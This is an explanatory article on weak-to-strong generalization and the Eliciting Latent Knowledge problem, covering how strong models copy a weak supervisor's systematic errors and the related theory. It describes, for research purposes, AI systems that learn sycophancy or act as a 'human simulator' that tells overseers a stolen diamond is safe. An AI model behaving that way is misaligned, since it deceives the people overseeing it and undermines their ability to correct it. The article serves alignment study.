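# Techniques for Making a Strong Model Follow Its Own Knowledge Instead of Its Supervisor's Mistakes

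## Weak supervisors, strong students and errors that follow a pattern

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Interest in it comes mostly from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers steer today's language models by having people judge the models' answers and then training on the judgements. This works as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model writes a long program or a proof beyond its judges' competence, the judges will sometimes be wrong about things the model could have got right, and the developers will then train the model on the wrong judgements.

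How much harm this does depends on how language models are trained. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and in the process it picks up grammar, facts, chess notation and much else. Finetuning is a much shorter round of training that follows, on examples of one task, each labeled with the desired answer. By then the model may already have most of what the task needs. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for whatever a model can represent or compute about a question, whether or not its output shows it. Labels can teach a model something new, but here their main job is elicitation, which means getting the model to use what it already has.

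Finetuning reduces the loss, which measures how much the model's answers disagree with the labels. When the supervisor has made a mistake, a correct answer from the model raises the loss. A model can therefore do well in training by answering from its own knowledge, but it can do at least as well by predicting what the supervisor would say. Researchers have tried to push models towards using their own knowledge by changing the loss, training through models of intermediate size, discarding doubtful labels, searching the model's activations or answers for signs of truth, and helping the supervisor to label better. Whether these methods work depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

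### A small model in the human's place

Testing such techniques directly is awkward. If people cannot judge a task reliably, experimenters have no answer key either, and they cannot tell whether the trained model has improved on its supervisor. In December 2023 a team at OpenAI got round this by moving the whole problem down a level. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human and a large one in the place of the superhuman system, on tasks where the experimenters did have correct answers. Their procedure has three steps:

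1. Finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label fresh examples, and finetune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone.
3. Finetune a copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of everything the large model could do on the task with good supervision.

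The models all came from the GPT-4 family, had only been pretrained, and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The team developed its methods on the smaller models and a subset of the tasks, and held out GPT-4 itself and about half of the language tasks.

Those language tasks are 22 public benchmarks on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The team turned each into a yes-or-no problem and balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several question-and-answer pairs, each right or wrong. In the chess task, the model reads the moves that led to a position and must produce the best next move.

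The remaining task is reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with it. Burns and colleagues used the comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT, and studied only how accurately the model predicts preferences, without training a chatbot against it. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing of sizes, though by very different margins in the three task families.

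To compare those margins the team defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If a supervisor is right on 80% of questions, its student on 89%, and the ceiling is 95%, the student has gained 9 of a possible 15 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

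PGR depends on the ceiling as much as on the student. With a ceiling of 99%, the same nine-point gain would give a PGR of slightly under one half. It is also a net figure, so a PGR of 0 can come from a student that copied every one of the supervisor's mistakes or from one that corrected fifty of them and made fifty new ones. Computing PGR requires correct labels, both for the ceiling and for scoring, which nobody will have on the tasks that motivate the research.

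### A thousand claims

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A supervisor labels 1,000 claims as true or false, and half of them are in fact true. On 600 easy claims the supervisor is always right. On the 400 hard ones it cannot tell, so it goes by how expert the claim sounds, marking the expert-sounding ones true and the rest false. Among the hard claims, sounding expert has nothing to do with being true, which gives these groups:

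| Claims | In fact | Sounds expert? | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 300 true, 300 false | some do, some don't | always right |
| 100 hard | true | yes | true (right) |
| 100 hard | true | no | false (wrong) |
| 100 hard | false | yes | true (wrong) |
| 100 hard | false | no | false (right) |

The supervisor gets 800 of the 1,000 right, or 80%. Suppose a strong student could judge every claim correctly. Truthful answers would match 800 of the supervisor's labels, while copying the supervisor, who follows the truth on easy claims and the tone on hard ones, would match all 1,000. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours copying. A student that learns to copy will score 80% on new claims of the same kind, for a PGR of 0, even though it could judge them all correctly.

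A second supervisor is also right on 800 of the thousand claims, but its 200 errors fall at random. Where another rule departs from the truth, it matches the label with probability 0.2, while the truth matches it with probability 0.8. A rule that departs from the truth on $k$ claims is therefore expected to match $800 - 0.6k$ labels, which is always fewer than the truth matches. The rule that goes by tone on hard claims departs on 200, so it is expected to match 680. A large model could memorise which labels were wrong, but that would not help it on a new claim. The best prediction of what this supervisor will say about a new claim is the truth, so a model that imitates the supervisor as well as it can will answer honestly.

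Every technique in the field has to deal with both systematic errors, which follow a pattern the student can learn, and random errors, which don't. Whether a pattern is learnable depends on the student as well as the supervisor. To a student with no grasp of tone, the labels on the 400 hard claims would seem random, and right only half the time. Any rule it could form, including the truth, would match 200 of those labels on average. The labels would neither help nor mislead the student, so it would have to apply whatever it had learned from the easy claims.

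Research on label noise, which long predates work on weak-to-strong generalization, makes a similar distinction. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) separates instance-dependent noise, where the probability of a wrong label depends on the input even when the true label is fixed, from noise where it depends at most on the true label. Burns and colleagues point out that the errors of small language models are instance-dependent, which makes them harder to deal with than uniform noise.

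Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out how much harder. For each input they define a relative signal strength. With two classes, if $\eta$ is the probability that the true label is "true" and $\tilde\eta$ the probability that the noisy label is, the signal strength is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta - 1/2}{\eta - 1/2},\ 0\right\}$$

For a true claim in the example, $\eta$ is 1. With scattered errors, $\tilde\eta$ is 0.8, so the signal strength is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6, and by symmetry it is the same for false claims. The signal is weaker than with clean labels, but the correct label is still the more likely one for every claim. Their theorem then says that a learner that ignores the noise and fits the labels will approach the best possible classifier as the data grow, provided that it can represent that classifier. With patterned errors, the signal strength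 is 1 on 800 claims and 0 on the 200 where tone misleads the supervisor. For problems where the signal fails on a fifth of the cases, Zhu and colleagues prove that no learner with access to the noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below 10 percentage points, however many labels it sees. Fitting the labels as they stand can lead to an excess error of up to 20 points, as it does in this example.

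The proof covers learners that have only the noisy labels, "without additional assumptions". A pretrained student also has what it learned before seeing those labels, so the proof doesn't rule out techniques that use this knowledge. When the supervisor's errors are systematic, the correction has to come from the student or from an assumption about how it represents truth, because more labels from the same supervisor will only repeat the pattern.

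Burns and colleagues compared errors a student can imitate with random errors in a small synthetic experiment on science questions. When the student could reproduce its supervisor's predictions perfectly, it hardly improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student did substantially better than its labels. Supervisor accuracy alone also doesn't determine which supervisor to choose. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical analysis, gives a case in which the best way to weight the supervisors for the student's benefit depends on the direction of their errors, even when the size of those errors is fixed.

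There is some evidence that human supervisors make mistakes like the one in the example. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and in either simple or technical language, then had crowdworkers mark the errors. For comparison, they annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the text was assertive. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors they reported. So "sounds expert" is a realistic source of patterned error if it means a confident tone, but this study doesn't support it if it means complex language. Tone also only partly swayed the crowdworkers, whereas the supervisor in the example follows it completely.

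The same study, by Hosking and colleagues, found that factual errors lowered people's overall ratings of an answer much less than refusals did. This matters for the reward-modelling task, where the "correct" labels are people's preferences between replies. The strong ceiling there measures how well a model predicts human raters, including whatever habits they have, so a PGR of 1 would not mean that the model had overcome those habits.

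### How the stand-in differs from people supervising superhuman systems

Burns and colleagues name two main ways their setup differs from the situation it is meant to represent, and both probably make the results look better than they should.

One difference between supervision by a small model and supervision by people is called imitation saliency. Saliency is how prominent a concept is in a model's internal representations, and so how easily training picks it up. Future models will very likely be good at predicting what people think and say, especially if developers keep pretraining them on human writing. GPT-4's pretraining did not make it especially good at predicting the mistakes of a much smaller language model. In the example of the thousand claims, a model trained on human text will readily recognize which claims sound expert to a person, but it may have no similar way to predict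 a small model's mistakes, and errors that the student finds hard to predict behave more like scattered ones. A student that answers as its human supervisor would, known as a human simulator, may therefore be a much more likely outcome when the supervisors are real people.

The team tested an extreme version of this by adding the weak supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so that the student could simply copy it. Average PGR under plain finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. No real supervisor includes its answers in the prompt like that, so human supervision falls somewhere between this case and the original experiments, though these data don't show where.

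The other difference is pretraining leakage. The large models were pretrained on human text that very likely contained questions much like the ones in the benchmarks, with their answers. Burns and colleagues give simple science questions as an example. The chess task has a milder version of the same problem, since the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Knowledge that a model has seen people write down is presumably easier to elicit than knowledge it worked out for itself, and a superhuman model's most valuable knowledge would be the second kind.

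The team tested this difference with images, where it is easier to probe. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the test images right. The strong students were linear probes, which are simple classifiers on top of a larger network's internal activations. The larger networks were two versions of DINO, which had learned from images without labels. With the smaller version, the student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. With the larger version, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a lower PGR of 0.42 even though it gained more accuracy.

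A student can evidently beat its supervisor on a task whose answers were absent from its pretraining. But people invented the test's categories and can easily check them, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge beyond human reach. It also doesn't test imitation saliency, because there is no particular reason to expect a network that learned from unlabelled images to be good at predicting AlexNet's mistakes.

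## What a strong model copies when it is trained on weak labels

The simplest way to use a weak supervisor is to finetune the strong student on the supervisor's labels with the ordinary loss. Burns and colleagues call this naive finetuning, and it is the baseline for judging more complex techniques.

Training differed a little between the task families. On the language tasks the supervisor's labels were probabilities, and the student went through them twice. The team then kept the version of the student that agreed best with weak labels it had not trained on. In chess the student went five times through 50,000 puzzles, each labelled with the supervisor's most likely move. In reward modelling the student saw each comparison once. The results were very uneven:

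| Task family | PGR with naive finetuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median of 22) | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when student and supervisor are close in size | falls |
| Reward modelling | usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | stays low |

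Weak supervision may have succeeded on language tasks partly because the largest models needed little elicitation. On seven of these tasks, the team put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and did no finetuning. Small models did badly, but on many of the tasks the largest came close to the results of finetuning on correct labels. Even a poor supervisor may be enough to get such a model to do a task it is already capable of.

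PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it doesn't show whether training helped or hurt the strong model itself. The models in the chess experiments had seen chess games in pretraining, so they could predict moves before any finetuning. After finetuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, some students found the best move less often than they had before. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, since it only has to do better than its weak supervisor.

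### Signs of copying

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. They can agree on a correct answer only when the supervisor is right, so if agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, they must also share some wrong answers. For example, if a supervisor is right on 80% of questions and its student agrees with it on 88%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 8% of questions, or two fifths of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, in all three task families and at all model sizes.

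A student can make the same errors as its supervisor without imitating it. Some questions are hard for models of any size, so a student trained on correct labels would also miss some of the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

Better evidence comes from tracking the student's accuracy on correct labels during training. In reward modelling, accuracy typically rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the student had seen all the data once. Ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, cannot explain this fall, because the student was still seeing each example for the first time. The student must be learning something general about the labels that makes it less accurate, most likely the supervisor's pattern of mistakes.

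To measure how much this hurts performance, the team stopped training when accuracy on correct labels peaked. In reward modelling this raised PGR by about 0.05. On the language tasks it raised PGR by 0.15 over the end of training, and by 0.10 over stopping where agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. These gains may be slightly overestimated, because choosing the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. Stopping on correct labels is also impractical, since anyone who had those labels could train on them. Stopping on weak labels is practical, but it recovered only around a third of the loss on the language tasks. That makes sense, because a student that has learned the supervisor's errors will also score well on held-out weak labels.

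A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still hold knowledge that it doesn't use in its answers. Before any finetuning, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the strong model's activations reached 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, against 82% for finetuning the model on correct labels. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, a probe trained with correct labels reached 78%, which was noticeably more accurate than the finetuned model's own answers. So finetuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. But because the probe was trained with correct labels, this experiment doesn't show how to elicit that knowledge with weak labels alone.

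### Larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even without early stopping. One would expect the opposite, since a larger student has more capacity to copy and its training rewards agreement with the labels. On a yes-or-no question, disagreeing with a wrong answer means being right, so in those tasks the finding partly restates that larger students corrected more of the mistakes. But it also means that they didn't use their extra capacity to fit the supervisor more closely. Burns and colleagues tentatively suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited.

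This is good news only if the errors that matter are also hard to fit. A model pretrained on human writing may find human mistakes easy to fit, and the trend with size could then reverse, because a larger model would predict people better. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two strong models equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalize worse under naive finetuning. They also found that generalization varied greatly with the kind of error, even when the supervisor's accuracy stayed the same.

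One version of their synthetic experiment on science questions separates the two kinds of error. The supervisor was a linear probe that used 300 of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes. The team then added random errors to the probe's labels. The student recovered only roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the added noise, because it averaged away the random errors but kept the ones with a pattern.

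A likely human counterpart is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training models on descriptions of their evaluators, uses it as an example of an error that students will learn. When raters reward agreeable answers, the simple rule of agreeing with the user removes a lot of loss at once, so a student is likely to learn it. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, but the argument fits the synthetic result.

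### How much a student gains by failing to fit

The theory of weak-to-strong generalization asks when a student that does its best to fit the weak labels will nevertheless end up closer to the truth. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, answered it for tasks where the label is a number. Write $d(f, g)$ for the average squared difference between two functions' outputs. Let $t$ be the correct labelling, $w$ the supervisor's labelling, and $s$ the function the student learns when it fits $w$ as closely as it can. Their result is

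$$d(s, t) \;\le\; d(w, t) - d(s, w)$$

The last term, the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels, is called the misfit. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least that amount.

The proof treats all the functions that finetuning could turn the student into as a region of space, with the truth inside it and the supervisor outside. Training on the supervisor's labels moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. If the region is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), the lines from that nearest point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

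An illustration with invented numbers shows which errors survive. Suppose the supervisor's rating of a claim is the correct rating, plus half the claim's score for tone, plus half its score for some quirk of the supervisor's own. Let the three quantities be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's error is then 0.25 from tone plus 0.25 from the quirk, or 0.5 in all. Three students, each adjusting only a final linear layer, would learn the following:

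| Features the student can use | What it learns | Misfit | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct rating | the correct rating | 0.5 | 0 |
| correct rating, tone | correct rating plus half of tone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| correct rating, tone, quirk | the supervisor's rating | 0 | 0.5 |

The student copies the supervisor errors it can represent and drops the rest. The theorem makes no assumption about the supervisor's errors, so it also holds for systematic ones, but it may guarantee no gain for them. When the student can represent the whole error pattern, the misfit and the gain are both zero.

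The most capable student in the table does worst, whereas the larger students in the experiments copied less. These results are compatible because the theorem describes a student that fits the weak labels as well as its features allow over the whole distribution of inputs, while real finetuning uses limited data and stops early. The accuracy curves that rise and then fall suggest that students learn the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later. How soon training ends and how prominent the errors are in the student's representations therefore probably matter as much as whether the student can represent those errors at all.

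The theorem also assumes that the student can learn the true function and that the set of functions it can learn is convex. Convexity holds when developers train only the last linear layer but generally fails when they finetune a whole network. Charikar and colleagues relax the other conditions, which adds error terms. One grows with the square root of the distance between the true function and the closest function the student can learn. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. When the set of functions is not convex, it considers weighted averages of several strong models, with an error term that approaches zero as the number of models grows.

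Misfit is practical to measure because it doesn't require correct labels, but it indicates a gain only if the student can represent the true function. A student too limited for the task will also fit the weak labels badly, so its misfit can be large even when it hasn't improved on its supervisor. To choose between supervisors, Charikar and colleagues suggest taking the one with the smallest difference between its error and the student's misfit, which requires knowing each supervisor's error.

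*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error and traces the main limits on its performance to the weak model and the training objective. It recommends starting with a supervisor that is accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and not training the student for too long. Burns and colleagues had described the extreme case, in which naive finetuning on unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. The misfit inequality adds the condition that the student must be able to represent what it is imitating. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that training on biased weak labels does not give a consistent estimate of the true function, meaning one that converges to the truth as the data grow.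 Mixing in data from another source does not generally help if that source is also biased.

Which errors a strong model inherits depends on both models. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, locate the harmful errors in the overlap between what the strong model represents prominently and what the weak model does not. Errors there keep the strong model below its ceiling. In the paper's experiments, a measure of this overlap correlated strongly with performance.

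### Wrong labels among correct neighbours

In a second line of theory, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) showed in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can correct wrong labels when the wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Neighbours are inputs that the student tends to treat alike, such as two wordings of the same question.

The condition is called expansion, and Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, state it formally in work that builds on this result. Let $A$ be the inputs with correct labels, $B$ those with wrong ones, and $N(U)$ the neighbours of a set $U$. Expansion with constants $c$ and $q$ requires that, for every part $U$ of $B$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of it,

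$$P(N(U) \mid A) > c \cdot P(U \mid B)$$

Suppose a supervisor labels 800 inputs correctly and 200 wrongly, and $c$ is 1. Any 20 of the wrongly labelled inputs (a tenth of them) must then have more than 80 correctly labelled neighbours (a tenth of the correct ones). Because the student treats neighbours alike, copying those 20 errors would mean giving the same wrong answer to most of these neighbours. It would match 20 more of the weak labels but miss many more than 20 others. The student therefore fits the weak labels best overall by disagreeing with them on those 20 inputs.

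This argument assumes that the student's answers are stable across neighbours and that no large group of errors is cut off from correct labels. A patterned error can easily create such a group. For example, a supervisor who judges hard claims by how expert they sound will mark nearly all the plainly worded ones false. If the student groups claims by tone, a true claim in plain words has neighbours that are nearly all marked false, so nothing pushes the student to correct its label. If the student groups claims by content, the neighbours include expert-sounding versions of the same claim, which are correctly marked true. Those versions must still outweigh the plain ones, because an even split gives the student no reason to prefer either answer.

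### Supervisors that learned a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a cue that usually goes with the right answer without determining it. If most photographs of cows in a dataset show pastures and most of camels show deserts, a classifier can score well by relying on the background, but it will then fail on the minority of pictures that show cows in deserts. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when such a classifier supervises a stronger one.

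They used four image benchmarks and paired five pretrained vision models in ten ways, with the stronger model of each pair as the student. They froze every network and trained only a final classification layer. The design depends on the share of minority examples in the data that trained the supervisor, $a$, and their share in the data that the supervisor then labelled for the student, $b$. The original training data had a minority share of 5% or 0.5% in three of the benchmarks and no minority examples in the fourth. The test data were balanced.

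On average over the pairs, the student still beat a biased supervisor when both had the same imbalanced mix of data. Balancing only the student's data tended to make matters worse, although balancing the training data is the usual remedy for spurious correlations. The table counts the pairs in which the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor moved in the stated direction as $b$ increased.

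| Benchmark | What is correlated | Balanced supervisor: gain grew | Biased supervisor: gain shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type and background | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | age and gender | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | object and background | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Each supervisor stayed the same while the student's data changed, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. The gain seems to shrink because a biased supervisor labels the majority group well and makes its mistakes on the minority group, so adding minority examples gives the student more labels that are wrong in the same way. In line with this, the examples on which students of biased supervisors were most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. Liu and colleagues use this observation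 in their remedy, which retrains the student on its most confident examples.

Their theory, for a regression version of the problem, predicts the same effect. In the simplest case the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the student has plenty of data, and the test set is balanced. The gain is then proportional to

$$(p - 1) + M\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)^2 - (b - a)^2\right]$$

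where $p$ measures how many dimensions the supervisor's representation of the groups takes up, and $M$ how far apart the groups lie in it. With $a = b = 0.1$ the bracket is 0.16. Balancing only the student's data, so that $b = 0.5$, brings it down to 0, and this part of the gain disappears. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$ it is $-0.08$, and if the groups are far enough apart the student ends up worse than its supervisor, no matter how many labels it gets.

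The supervisor's bias in this theory is fairly mild, because it comes from having too few labelled examples and would disappear with enough of them. More examples would not help a person who goes by tone because the claims are too hard to judge. The experiments come closer to a bias that more examples would not fix, particularly on ImageNet-9, where the biased supervisor had never seen an object against the wrong kind of background. But they tested image classifiers whose internal representations were frozen. Finetuning a whole language model on biased labels can also make the bias more prominent inside the model, and experiments on frozen networks cannot show how quickly that would happen.

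## Why a model of the supervisor's beliefs competes with the model's own knowledge

Student models copy errors in their training labels. One precaution is to train a model only on questions that people can answer reliably, but the model could still be untruthful on harder ones, even if every label is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why. The report came from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, and the problem it describes is usually called ELK, after its title.

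### The guarded vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose many sensors and locks are too complicated for the owner to operate. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tests many sequences on the predictor, and the system carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

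Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must compute what would happen in the room, so it must represent the theft somewhere. If the owner could get a truthful answer from it about whether the diamond was still there, the tampering would not mislead them.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. People train the reporter on scenes they fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger system does something nobody can follow. This seems plausible at first, because the predictor already understands the scene and the most natural way to answer may be to put that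 understanding into words.

To show what else the reporter could learn, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, which allows inferences from what is observed to what is not. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Two reporters could then arise:

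- The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the point in space where the diamond is and reports which of the human's descriptions fits.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

If a thief has replaced the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator will answer that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator will answer that it is safe. In the training scenes, however, people always reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Adding more such scenes would not change this. If people make even one mistake in the training scenes, the human simulator has the lower loss.

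The same thing happens with the thousand claims if the supervisor, who judges the hard ones by tone, labels only the 600 easy ones. Truthful answers and copying the supervisor then both match every label. Using only reliable labels removes the advantage of copying but gives truthful answers no advantage either, so the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

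Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. Their method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any plausible situation in which it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the strategy, because they want one that works however a future model reasons. Their counterexamples are therefore evidence of what could happen, but little evidence of how likely it is. Christiano put the chance that this worst-case version of the problem has a solution at perhaps 50%.

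### Remedies and their counterexamples

One remedy is to produce labels that the human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. A reporter that gives the onlookers' answers will make mistakes on these scenes. But the operator can use only tricks that a person could think of. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses that people could find in the camera's software. A reporter that simulates a person who checks for all hundred will label every such scene correctly but still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

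AI assistants could teach the operator more, so that the operator could label more cases correctly. But the human simulator could then simulate this better-informed person. Teaching would solve the problem only if the assisted operator learned everything relevant that the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect this with a reasonable amount of resources, since training a large network may take far fewer resources to acquire some kinds of knowledge than people would need to acquire it by reasoning and experiment, even with help.

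The other kind of remedy accepts that both reporters fit the labels, and penalizes something that only the human simulator does. Training then minimizes

$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins.

The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons about everything in the scene, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to the human's. This suggests penalizing complicated reporters to favor the direct translator. But the penalty can fail when the predictor is very large, because the mapping can grow with the predictor while the model of the human stays the same size. For example, if the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, "how many people are in the room" may be an extremely complicated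 function of its variables.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a few simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules people use to predict the objects' behavior grow more slowly, so when the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

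Penalizing computation time could favour the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, whereas the human simulator has to run a person's reasoning from the beginning for each question. A possible counterexample is a predictor so large that the lookup is slow. But the human simulator could become slower too, because some inference problems can use as much computation as is available. For the counterexample to work, the training questions must also be easy enough for human-style inference to answer them all correctly with little computation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of harder questions that would make the penalty favour the direct translator, and found this approach more hopeful than the earlier remedies.

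A human simulator considers each scene separately, so its answers may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose an innocent-looking action corrupts the camera 49% of the time, and the vault really stops the thief 1% of the time. People don't understand the action and put the chance of tampering at 1%. The diamond will appear safe in about half of the scenes. In each of those scenes, a person will think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that both at once is very unlikely.

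Across all the scenes, the human simulator will then report about a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance of a successful defence, and less than a 1% chance of both. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The actual events are independent, with very different probabilities, and the direct translator's answers will reflect this. Penalizing such unexplained correlations would therefore penalize the human simulator.

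The counterexample is a reporter that starts with the answers a person would give and then adjusts them to remove the suspicious correlations. To do this, it needs information about the direction of people's errors. It could get this from a model only slightly better than the human's, which would take little computation compared with consulting an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give the direct translator a large advantage.

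The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for further ideas, and its *ELK prize results* include a proposal that uses pairs of scenes with identical video. The diamond is safe in one scene and gone in the other. The human simulator relies on the video and gives the same answers for both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. The counterexample is a disguised human simulator, which would still answer from human beliefs but also earn the reward.

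### What errors in the labels add

All these remedies assume perfect labels. When the labels contain systematic errors, the penalty also has to outweigh the advantage of copying them. The thousand claims give an idea of how much this requires. Let the label loss be the share of labels that a rule fails to match. Copying has a loss of 0 and the truth a loss of 0.2. Marking every claim true has a loss of 0.5, since the supervisor calls half of the claims true, but it is so simple that its penalty is roughly 0. If $c_t$ is the penalty on the truth and $c_s$ the penalty on copying the supervisor, the truth wins against both rivals only if

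$$0.2 + \lambda c_t < \lambda c_s \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 + \lambda c_t < 0.5$$

A suitable $\lambda$ exists only if $c_s$ is more than five thirds of $c_t$. Below that ratio, any penalty strong enough to prevent copying also makes marking every claim true a better strategy than answering the question. On the 600 easy claims alone, a small enough $\lambda$ works whenever $c_s$ is greater than $c_t$.

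Christiano and colleagues treat data errors, which they discuss in an appendix, as the more tractable problem. A training procedure that favours honesty when the labels are perfect will also tolerate some small rate of error. They suggest penalizing only answers that people confidently judge to be wrong, using an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. They think these measures might achieve an error rate of one in a billion. Weak supervisors in experiments are wrong far more often, so a technique that works with them has to overcome a problem that ELK mostly sets aside.

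### Five properties that truth shares with opinion

A technique that cannot check answers has to select for some property that true answers should have. The main ones are confidence, consistency, salience, simplicity and predictability. If an accurate model of human opinion has the same property, selecting for it doesn't distinguish that model from the strong model's own knowledge. The thousand claims are a convenient test because the supervisor's rule is explicit and the student can both judge every claim and recognize its tone.

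Rewarding confidence helps when the student is sure of the truth but unsure what the supervisor will say. In the example it is sure of both, because the supervisor marks every expert-sounding hard claim true. A student that has noticed this can predict the label as confidently as it can judge the claim. If the supervisor's verdicts on hard claims were erratic, or the supervisor admitted to not knowing, a student that predicted the supervisor well would be unsure of the labels on those claims, and the reward would favour the truth.

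Whether a consistency check can rule out a model of the supervisor depends on what it checks. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for a feature in a model's activations that is confident and consistent under negation, meaning that the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question add up to 1. A supervisor's rule of labelling expert-sounding claims "true" satisfies both conditions, because it marks each claim either true or false. The rule would fail a stricter check that compared a claim with its denial, since it would label both "true" if they sounded equally expert, and a model of the supervisor would repeat the contradiction. Consistency checks can therefore expose careless judgement, but they will find few contradictions in the judgements of people who hold a coherent false theory.

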